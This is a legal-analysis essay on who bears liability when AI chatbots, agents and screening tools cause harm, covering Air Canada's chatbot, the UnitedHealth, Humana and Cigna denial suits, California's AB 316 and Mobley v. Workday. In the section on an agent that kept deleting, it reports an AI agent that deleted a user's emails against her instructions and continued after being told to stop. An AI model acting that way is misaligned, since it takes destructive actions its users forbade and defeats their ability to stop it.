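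In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which the law firm Lerners says required Moffatt to show that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its chatbot made an untrue statement, the airline was negligent in making it, Moffatt relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss.

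Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on its website. The tribunal answered that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a site against another, which in effect put the duty to check on the deployer.

The airline also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. In a post to an academic mailing list, Low (2024) picked out the passage that made the case famous. In it, the tribunal wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Retellings tend to drop "in effect" and report that the airline claimed its chatbot was a legal person. The tribunal was describing the airline's argument in its own words, and complained that the airline never explained it.

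The tribunal held that the chatbot was "still just a part" of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything there. Because the tribunal treated the chatbot's statement as the company's own, it didn't need to decide whether software can be a legal agent. Barry Sookman's blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes this as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools, which seems right.

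The decision doesn't bind any court, and Hedley (2024), who started the mailing-list discussion, thought the analysis was done "rather superficially". Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked or what it had done to keep it accurate, so an airline with good testing records might win on similar facts. The phrase "part of the website" also describes a chatbot better than an AI agent that logs in to someone else's booking system. The reasoning applies easily when an AI agent only sends a message, as the organiser's did, because the email is as much the university's statement as a web page is. But if the agent deletes a file or pays a stranger, there may be no statement to rely on.

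### Older doctrines and how well they fit

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and trained them. A delivery firm pays when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist. The speaker would want to rely on this doctrine because she wouldn't have to prove that the university itself did anything wrong, but she would have to show that an employee did. An AI agent isn't an employee, and it can't be negligent, since only a legal person can owe a duty of care.

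If the organiser carelessly pointed the AI agent at last year's calendar, the university is vicariously liable for her carelessness. If she did everything sensibly and the agent misread the month, the university is not vicariously liable, because no employee did anything wrong. An organisation that replaces a careless clerk with equally error-prone software may therefore owe less. Vicarious liability fits AI agents worse than any of the other doctrines, but it would also do the most to help the people they harm.

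Apparent authority lets an outsider hold an organisation to a deal that its representative had no permission to make, if the organisation's own conduct led the outsider reasonably to believe the representative had it. A venue that accepts a $6,000 order from a purchasing manager needn't know that her limit is $5,000. Strictly, the doctrine doesn't cover software, which isn't a legal agent, but the test is fairly easy to apply to it because it depends on what the organisation showed to outsiders. A university that lets an AI agent send bookings from an official address has shown the venue that those bookings are genuine. The test also protects deployers from people who exploit an agent's mistakes. A customer who talks a car dealer's chatbot into selling him a new car for a dollar can hardly claim he believed the dealer intended to sell at that price.

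American law is more direct about contracts. Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act "without review or action by an individual". Under the Act, such programs can form a contract even if no person knew the terms. If the AI agent books a hall for $900 when the organiser wanted one for $450, the university can't get out of the contract on the ground that nobody approved the booking. It may be able to if the venue knew or should have known that the order was a mistake, as it could if a human employee had made the mistake. The Act also lets an individual cancel over her own error when someone else's program gave her no chance to correct it, but that doesn't help an organisation whose own program made the error.

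The drafters had preset programs in mind, but in their official commentary they foresaw software that would act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition if it arrived. The bigger limitation is that these rules only determine whether a contract exists, and the speaker's train ticket was not part of any contract with the university.

Negligence fits AI agents best because it depends on whether the organisation took reasonable care in choosing the software, setting its limits and watching it work, all of which people do. American judges sometimes use a comparison that Judge Learned Hand made in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, under which a precaution is reasonable if its burden is less than the harm multiplied by the probability of the harm. Suppose the organiser takes two minutes to check a message to forty people, and a wrong date wastes half an hour for each of them, or 1,200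 minutes in all. A check that catches every error is worthwhile if more than one message in 600 is wrong. If she catches only 40 per cent of errors, the threshold rises to one in 240.

Courts don't usually calculate like this, and few organisations know their error rates, but an organisation that keeps logs might be able to work out its own, as might a lawyer who obtains them. Negligence is difficult for the person harmed because she must prove what careful supervision would have involved, with little settled practice to point to, and because courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. Her claim over the email is easier to make as misrepresentation, which is an established exception to that reluctance.

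Product liability applies to the vendor. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective design, or for failing to warn of a danger, even to people who never bought anything from it. The doctrine developed around physical goods such as cars and ladders, and American courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. It usually excludes purely financial loss, which is the typical harm from an office AI agent. Defects are also hard to identify when the same software behaves differently for each deployer, and the vendor will blame the permissions the deployer set. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not the loss of business data or purely financial losses such as a wasted train fare.

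The vendor may also be liable as the deployer's legal agent, a theory that a job applicant is using in *Mobley v. Workday*.

### Insurers that promised a doctor

Some of the largest claims now pending against deployers rest on a simpler point, that the company promised a person would decide.

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the American public insurance for older people. It told members in plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care. Members and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company instead let a program called nH Predict decide when to stop paying for nursing and rehabilitation. The program estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing her with similar past patients. The plaintiffs allege that staff had to follow its estimates or risk dismissal. HEALTH CARE un-covered's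 *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026), a commentary critical of insurers, cites internal documents showing a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims. Those claims would have required Judge John Tunheim to decide whether the denials, or the use of software to make them, were reasonable. Federal Medicare rules govern how these insurers make coverage decisions and displace state law on the subject. The two contract claims survived because deciding them only requires comparing what UnitedHealth did with what it had written. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's four-stage appeal process. They allege that UnitedHealth sent a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid any claim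 that got close to the end, so that nobody could finish.

The case survived because the documents promised human judgment. Without that promise, these plaintiffs might have had nothing left to sue on. A cynical insurer could therefore delete it. Medicare regulations would still require a suitable health professional to review denials on medical grounds, but patients would depend on the regulator to enforce that requirement.

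UnitedHealth denied using nH Predict at all, according to Judge Tunheim's opinion. That may be a loose summary, because by 2026 the company was arguing that it used the program but not for coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that the tool is a guide that helps the company tell providers and families what care a patient may need.

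The figure most often quoted against the company is the complaint's claim that appeals reversed over 90 per cent of the denials, which is often restated as a "90 per cent error rate". According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the complaint also says that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those figures, fewer than two denials in every thousand have been shown to be wrong, and nobody knows how many of the rest were. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the true error rate may be well below 90 per cent and still be alarming.

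The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) widened the case in March by requiring UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce performance, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend care, along with what its internal AI Review Board wrote about the program and the names of the board's members. It can withhold the source code, data and rules. An organisation with an oversight committee can therefore expect the other side in a lawsuit to read the committee's minutes, and minutes showing that nobody asked about overrides would be damaging.

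No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. In May, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. The plaintiffs' possible damages include the extra they say members paid for plans with a human decision-maker. In the summer, UnitedHealth sought to add a "filed-rate" defence, which bars challenges to prices that a regulator has approved. In August, the plaintiffs answered in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that UnitedHealth could have raised this defence months earlier.

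Humana, another Medicare Advantage insurer, faces a similar suit over the same program. MLex's *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI* (2025) reported in August that a Kentucky judge had let members proceed with their claims. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gave the members until 15 October 2026 to file their class motion and Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond.

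Cigna's case is closer to a dispute about human-in-the-loop rules, because doctors did sign the denials. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) summarises the ProPublica reporting that prompted the case. Over two months in 2022, Cigna used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 payment requests, and its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The plaintiffs say their policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* quotes Cigna's reply that the suits rest on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

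In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and noted that the judge had dismissed every plaintiff's claim for the benefits themselves. The remaining plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to certify a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). If the case reaches a decision on the facts, it could show whether 1.2 seconds of a qualified doctor's time is enough to keep a promise that a doctor will decide.

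### Laws against blaming the software

Two states have legislated against the argument that the software did it, and their laws differ a good deal in reach.

Connecticut's governor signed Senate Bill 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Butler in *Connecticut enacts new AI legislation*. The bill adds a rule to the state's employment discrimination law that an employer's use of automated decision technology is no defence to a complaint. Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* reports that this rule took effect on 1 October 2026, and that a separate duty to tell applicants and employees about the technology takes effect on 1 October 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the duty to disclose, but people affected by discrimination can still bring complaints themselves.

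Employers were already liable for discriminatory decisions however they made them, so the ban mostly removes an argument that would have failed anyway. A clause quoted in Mondaq's *Connecticut passes legislation regulating the use of AI in employment decisions* may matter more. It instructs courts and the state agency to consider "any evidence, or lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing", including how good and how recent the testing was and what the employer did about the results. An employer can use good testing in its favour, while a complainant can use the absence of testing against it. An employer that found a problem and carried on is probably in the worst position.

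California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from asserting as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It covers any kind of harm and applies to vendors as well as deployers. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

The section is narrower than some headlines suggest. It doesn't make anyone liable, so the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, under the ordinary duty of care that the California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists as existing law. It also preserves every other defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". A deployer can't argue that the AI agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. These arguments are nearly the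 same, and courts will have to decide where one ends and the other begins.

Courts will probably ask whose conduct the argument is about. The section bars a defendant from arguing that "the AI agent chose to delete the files", because that puts the responsibility on the software. The defendant can still argue that "no careful company would have expected this product to delete files", because that concerns the company's own care. Defendants can also point to the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". Software is neither a person nor an entity, so a jury can divide the blame between vendor, deployer and plaintiff but can't assign a share to the AI agent.

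### The employee nearest the accident

These rules settle what a company owes to outsiders, but they don't stop it from blaming its own staff. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that a person working with an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

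One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, and the operators thought the valve was shut. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Its autopilot had switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, mishandled the aircraft. In both cases, public blame fell more on the people at the controls than on the design that had confused them.

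A later case shows a clearer division of responsibility. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety operator had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed the operator's inattention, but also found that Uber had supervised its operators poorly and done too little to keep them from becoming complacent about the automation. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors decided that the company had no criminal liability. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

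The case also shows a weakness in the idea. The operator was looking at her phone, and people at the controls do sometimes fail at jobs they could have done. Responsibility should depend on how much control the person had. A Cigna doctor with 1.2 seconds per claim had almost no control over any single claim, though he could have refused to work that way.

Human-in-the-loop rules can accidentally turn employees into crumple zones, who take the blame for decisions they had little control over. The University of Vermont's rule, which treats an AI agent's acts as those of the employee who authorised it, encourages care if she controls the agent's settings and has time to review its actions. If her department requires her to use the agent for 300 actions a day, the rule makes her responsible for 300 decisions she couldn't have read. The clearest warning sign is an approver who can't realistically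 refuse.

The law offers employees some protection from paying damages. An employee who is negligent at work can be personally liable alongside her employer, but people usually sue the employer because it has the money. California requires employers to cover losses employees incur in doing their jobs. No such rule protects employees from dismissal or a bad appraisal.

### An AI agent that kept deleting

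In Yan's account, an AI agent deleted a safety researcher's emails against her instructions. She lost only her own messages, so nobody had much reason to sue.

Suppose the same thing happened to the organiser in a shared work inbox, and the deleted messages included the only copy of a design that a small printing firm had sent for the workshop. The firm puts its loss at $20,000. The university responds that the AI agent ignored the organiser's instruction.

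If the AI agent had placed an order instead, the university's instruction to ask first would have made no difference, because it was a private limit and the printer could have relied on the authority the university appeared to give the agent. Deletion isn't a contract, so the firm would have to claim negligence. The university would point to its instruction, and the firm could reply that the university should have used a setting that blocked deletion, as Singapore's guidance would suggest, instead of relying on a prompt. Each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee, so it gets harder every year to argue that nobody could have expected this. In California, the university couldn't defend itself by arguing that the AI agent acted autonomously.

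The vendor looks more exposed here than in most cases, because an AI agent that continues after its user tells it to stop has an obvious design problem. But the firm lost business data, a loss that the EU's directive excludes and that American product liability law may treat as purely financial. The firm would have to show that the vendor owed it a duty of care, and the vendor would argue that it owed none because it did not know the firm existed.

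The organiser gave a sensible instruction and tried to stop the AI agent. Blaming her because the log shows her account would be a clear example of a crumple zone. Blame would be more justified if she had switched off a block on deletion to save time.

If a Californian jury finds the university and the vendor negligent, and assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the university, 30 per cent to the vendor and 10 per cent to the printing firm for keeping no copy, the firm recovers $18,000. California makes defendants jointly liable for financial losses, so the firm can collect the full amount from the university, which then has to pursue the vendor for $6,000. Whether the university gets that money depends on its contract with the vendor, including any indemnity.

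## Discrimination claims over automated decisions

Unlike the printing firm, which knows what it lost and which AI agent deleted it, a job applicant rejected by software usually gets a short email and can't tell whether a person read her application. American discrimination law reduces this obstacle by letting applicants build a case from a tool's overall results, without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. The leading lawsuit over automated hiring, *Mobley v. Workday*, depends on that rule.

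### Proving discrimination from results

Disparate impact is unlawful discrimination that occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for jobs that employees without them were already doing well. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

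If an employer's screening tool gets 1,000 applications each from men and women and passes 300 men and 180 women, the pass rates are 30 and 18 per cent, so women pass at 0.6 times the rate of men. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to pass 240 women to reach 0.8.

The 0.8 figure is only a rule of thumb, and it can mislead. If the tool had passed 3 of 10 men and 2 of 11 women, the ratio would also be about 0.6, but passing one more woman would raise it to 0.9. A tool that passes 990 of 1,000 men and 900 of 1,000 women has a ratio of 0.91, well above 0.8, although it rejects ten times as many women as men. Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain the gap. If a tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in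 a billion times.

A disparity can be lawful if the employer shows that the tool measures something related to the job and necessary to the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to use a less discriminatory method that would have worked as well. For a lorry-driving job, an employer could easily justify a tool that rejects people without a lorry licence. A tool that marks down career gaps would be harder to justify for an office job, and it would probably reject more women.

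### Why reading the shortlist doesn't repair it

Now suppose the employer adds a human in the loop. A recruiter reads all 480 applications that passed, judges them carefully and fairly, and interviews one in six, which gives her 50 men and 30 women. That is 5 per cent of the men who applied and 3 per cent of the women, so the ratio is still 0.6. She never sees the applications of the 820 women whom the tool rejected.

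She could raise the ratio to 0.8 by interviewing 40 women, but then she would be interviewing 22 per cent of the women on her list and 17 per cent of the men. If she did that because they were women, she would be discriminating intentionally, which Title VII also prohibits.

Balanced final numbers don't protect an employer from a discrimination claim over an earlier screening step. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a written test had screened out a disproportionate number of Black candidates, though the state then promoted Black candidates at a higher overall rate than white ones. The Supreme Court held that the final figures were no defence against claims by the Black candidates who had failed the test.

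A reviewer who also reads the rejections may repair the disparity. If she restores 8 per cent of the rejected men and 8 per cent of the rejected women, 356 men and 246 women go through, and the ratio is 0.69. It rises above 0.8 only if she finds that the tool wrongly rejected many more women than men. If she restored 20 men and 90 women, for example, the ratio would be 0.84. Participants in the University of Washington's experiment largely reproduced a biased tool's preferences, so an employer shouldn't count on a reviewer finding the tool's mistakes.

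Comparing pass rates between groups of applicants and having the tool changed takes much less work, and Baum and Laux give this job to an overseer. The overseer needs to know the applicants' sex, race or age to do it, and many employers keep that information from whoever reads the applications.

### Suing the vendor: *Mobley v. Workday*

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his account. He is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, and he says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a post whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already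 doing there. On another occasion he applied at 12.55 a.m. and was rejected by 1.50 a.m.

Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. The federal laws he relied on bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. After dismissing his first complaint, Judge Rita Lin let a revised one go ahead on 12 July 2024. The statutes on race, age and disability all define an "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Lin held that a company can be such an agent if employers have handed it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had done so.

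At a hearing in Mobley v. Workday, the judge posed a hypothetical. A vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know what it does. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers could not be sued for intentional discrimination unless they knew. Nobody would then be liable for the discrimination if the vendor couldn't be.

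The ruling doesn't make every software company a legal agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly took part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Judge Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job, because that would let an employer escape the law by buying a discriminatory program instead of hiring a discriminatory firm. The legal agent in her reasoning is Workday, the company, which fits the usual rule that software can't be a legal agent itself.

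Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency failed because he had found the jobs himself and alleged no facts showing that Workday looked for candidates. His claim of intentional discrimination also failed, because he hadn't alleged that Workday meant to discriminate, and knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't enough to prove intent. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the order decided which claims Mobley could try to prove without making findings about how the software works.

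The weakest point of the theory is control. In ordinary agency law, a legal agent works under the control of whoever appointed it, but an employer can't inspect Workday's models or supervise them as they run. Chang (2026) replies in *Algorithm as Agent* that a right to control is enough even if nobody exercises it. Employers keep that right because they can switch features off, overrule results or end the contract. That is a reasonable reading of the *Restatement*, which allows a legal agent some independent judgement, but it is slightly in tension with Judge Lin's order. Part of her reason for distinguishing an earlier case, which had protected individual supervisors from liability, was that Workday's customers allegedly did not have tight control over its tools.

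### From one applicant to 15,000

The federal age discrimination law allows a collective action, in which people with similar claims join a lawsuit by opting in. A court can provisionally certify the group under a low standard, and the only consequence is that potential members receive notice of the lawsuit. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California did this in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* of 16 May 2025.

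The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". The order counts applicants as denied if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result wasn't a recommendation to hire, and that result either reached the employer or was an automatic rejection. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin left open whether anything below "strong" counts as a denial.

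Workday said that its software can't reject anyone without some participation by the employer. Judge Lin answered that the claim covered more than automatic rejection, and that someone with a "low" score could belong to the collective even if a recruiter made the final decision. She described the injury as having to compete "on unequal footing", which can happen to an applicant even if a recruiter later reads their file.

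Workday objected that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its platform in the period. That figure is for applications rather than people, and it does not reflect the limits in the definition. Judge Lin rejected the objection, writing that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

The court needed to know which employers had switched on the AI features to find out who qualified. According to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*, an order of 29 July 2025 required Workday to list the customers using features from HiredScore, a company it had bought in 2024. Workday resisted disclosing its general customer list, and HR Dive reported that Judge Lin accepted that disclosure could harm the company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) set out an arrangement in which applicants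 would type in the names of employers they had applied to, and an independent administrator would check them against a confidential list that Workday had to supply by 10 September. The court warned in the same notice that the plaintiffs would later have to prove that Workday's AI hadn't recommended them.

*Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Winston Cooks LLC, gave 7 March 2026 as the deadline for joining the case. More than 15,000 people joined.

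### The rulings of 2026

On 6 March 2026 Judge Lin decided that job applicants, not only existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts, for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held the opposite. Workday argued that the 2017 decision favouring applicants no longer stood after *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (HR Dive, 2026). Judge Lin replied that the 2017 decision hadn't depended on deference. She also found the longstanding view of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, persuasive in its own right.

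Workday asked that month for permission to appeal immediately. The collective covers only the age claims of its 15,000 members, so a higher court that sided with Workday on this point could end the collective without considering the software. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought press accounts had made too much of the ruling and summed it up as "not much, carry on". That fairly describes what changed, since the age claim was already going ahead, but the legal question remains the most vulnerable part of the case.

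The March order also dismissed the claims under California law, because the plaintiffs hadn't connected the alleged discrimination to the state. They tried again, and on 22 June the judge let the claims proceed. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the plaintiffs now alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday had objected that California law shouldn't govern a Texan's application for a job in Texas. The judge held that Workday can be liable under California law for its own conduct, without anyone first proving that a customer discriminated.

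A claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has had cancer, also survived. She alleges that the tools can detect signs of illness such as gaps in employment or patterns of medical leave. Judge Lin threw out a new race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a new theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff because the plaintiffs didn't have permission to add either. The June ruling decided only which claims could continue, though ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* presented it as the go-ahead for a class action.

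The plaintiffs have had less success getting evidence. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, she accepted that the data was privileged because lawyers had selected it and the purpose was legal advice. Workday could tell the public that it tests for bias without giving up the privilege. The plaintiffs therefore can't use the data to check a spokesperson's claim that the company "rigorously" tests its products.

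Beeler also held that Workday doesn't control its customers' applicant data and so doesn't have to produce it, though some customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. She ordered Workday to produce demographic reports on its own workforce, because the company uses the same tools to hire.

### "Employers decide"

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them continue as a group by certifying classes for race, sex, age and disability. Unlike the age collective, a class generally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs' main argument is that Workday used the same screening technology for all its customers, so one trial can decide whether it disadvantages a group.

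Workday responded on 10 November by opposing the classes and asking Judge Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The three features at issue are Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which scores how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for new vacancies. Two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to set them up. Recruiters and managers then decide whom to reject, so Workday argues that the court would have to examine every job separately.

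If recruiters really ignore the scores, the scores can't have caused the rejections. But a recruiter who makes every decision herself can still pass on a tool's bias if she opens applications from the top of its ranking and stops when she has enough. Records of how often recruiters opened low-scored applications would be better evidence of the scores' influence than either side's description, and employers are likely to hold them.

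Workday told ITPro that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". This defence helps the plaintiffs show control, their weakest point. Agency law requires much less than full control, only a right to control the legal agent's work, and customers in full control of their hiring would presumably have that right over Workday's screening. Workday needs to disprove instead that employers delegated anything to it. If it succeeds, the natural defendants are its own customers.

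Workday's criticisms of the evidence are more damaging. It says that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI assessed them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the plaintiffs' data doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation. In 2025 Judge Lin suggested that graduation years could stand in for age. If Workday is right, a collective action about age discrimination has reached its decisive hearing without a statistical comparison of older and younger applicants.

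Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same result, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This doesn't show that the features are fair, because most applications fail everywhere and only a comparison of rates would reveal a difference. But it weakens the inference that allowed the case to proceed in 2024, when Judge Lin treated Workday as the common denominator in Mobley's rejections. An applicant with a 5 per cent chance of getting past the first stage each time would be rejected 100 times in a row about 0.6 per cent of the time. With a 2 per cent chance, that rises to about 13 per cent. A long run of rejections is therefore a reason to investigate the software, but it proves little about whether the software discriminates.

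Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Workday wants the court to dismiss the 15,000 claims but leave people free to sue individually. Few people probably would, because someone who lost one chance at one job has little to claim. The plaintiffs also argue that expense and complexity make individual lawsuits unrealistic, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*.

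The plaintiffs' lawyers may be another obstacle, since a class needs lawyers who can represent it adequately. In January 2026, a week before their class motion was due, they asked for six more months. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) saw "serious questions as to their likely adequacy" unless they changed their approach or brought in other lawyers.

The hearing on both motions, on 9 March 2027, will decide who can sue together. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates against anyone.

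### Suing the employer, or using a different law

Arshon Harper took the more conventional route of suing the employer. In *Harper v. Sirius XM*, filed in a federal court in Michigan in August 2025, he alleged that he had applied for about 150 jobs at the radio company and got one interview. He blamed its screening software, supplied by iCIMS, which he said relied on details such as postcode and education that can stand in for race. He claimed both intentional discrimination and disparate impact.

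Suing the employer avoids the argument over legal agents, because Title VII plainly covers Sirius XM. Connecticut's new law would also stop an employer there from blaming its software. The statistics are easier to assemble because they cover one company's applicants and hiring records. However, a ruling against one employer would leave the vendor's other customers free to keep using the same tool, whereas a ruling against Workday could affect hundreds of employers.

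*Kistler v. Eightfold*, a California case from January 2026, relies on consumer reporting law rather than discrimination law. Eightfold AI sells software that ranks job applicants. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs say the company gathered information about them from unverified outside sources, without their knowledge or consent, to rate their "likelihood of success". They argue that this makes the software's output a consumer report, like a credit report. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires an employer to tell applicants before it obtains such a report, and to give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants can then dispute mistakes.

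If that argument succeeds, human review won't help much. Even if a recruiter reads every profile and weighs it sensibly, the applicant still won't have known that the profile existed or had a chance to correct it. The plaintiffs also don't need to show that the software treats any group worse. Their difficulty is showing that a 1970 law about credit bureaus covers a company that may say it only processes data for its customers. HR Dive described the case as ongoing in March 2026, and *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) still treated it as unresolved in November.

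In *Baker v. CVS*, Brendan Baker sued the pharmacy chain under a Massachusetts law that bans employers from giving lie-detector tests. He had recorded a video interview for a job there on a platform called HireVue, and he alleged that software then analysed his facial expressions to judge qualities such as honesty. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in February 2024, but CVS later settled, so no court decided whether software said to detect integrity is a lie detector. As in *Kistler*, careful human review wouldn't have resolved the complaint, which was that the employer shouldn't have used the test at all.

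### The federal government steps back

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC backed Mobley's opposition to Workday's motion to dismiss and cited its own guidance on how disparate impact applies to AI. On 27 January 2025, a week after President Trump took office, the agency removed its AI guidance from its website.

In April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and directs agencies to give such cases low priority. In December the Justice Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rules, though these covered organisations that receive federal money rather than employers as such.

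Private lawsuits continue because an executive order directs agencies and can't repeal a statute. Title VII still contains the disparate-impact provision that Congress added in 1991. An applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, but if the agency does nothing for 180 days she can ask for a notice that lets her sue. Chang points out that the theory that Workday is a legal agent rests on the words "any agent" in the statute and on the ordinary law of agency, not on the guidance that the EEOC withdrew.

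That argument is convincing for the vendor theory but less so for the age claim. Judge Lin relied partly on the EEOC's longstanding view that the age law protects applicants. If the agency reversed that view, Workday would have a better argument on appeal, although courts usually give less weight to a recent reversal than to a consistent position.

The retreat still leaves applicants worse off. A government investigator can demand an employer's records without paying for a lawsuit, whereas the *Mobley* plaintiffs have spent years trying to get records. Title VII also limits disparate-impact plaintiffs to remedies such as back pay and a court order to change the practice, and they cannot win punitive damages or damages for distress. Private lawyers therefore need very large groups to make these cases worth bringing, which is why the March hearing matters so much.

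State and local laws have filled part of the gap. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but Mills reports that the state comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", with misrouted complaints and superficial checks of employers' posted audits.

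### How far these cases concern AI agents

No plaintiff in these four lawsuits claims that an AI agent handled an application from start to finish. The tools in these cases score, rank or match people and pass the result to an employer. Workday's Fetch comes closest, because it searches a database for candidates, but it produces a list of suggestions for a recruiter.

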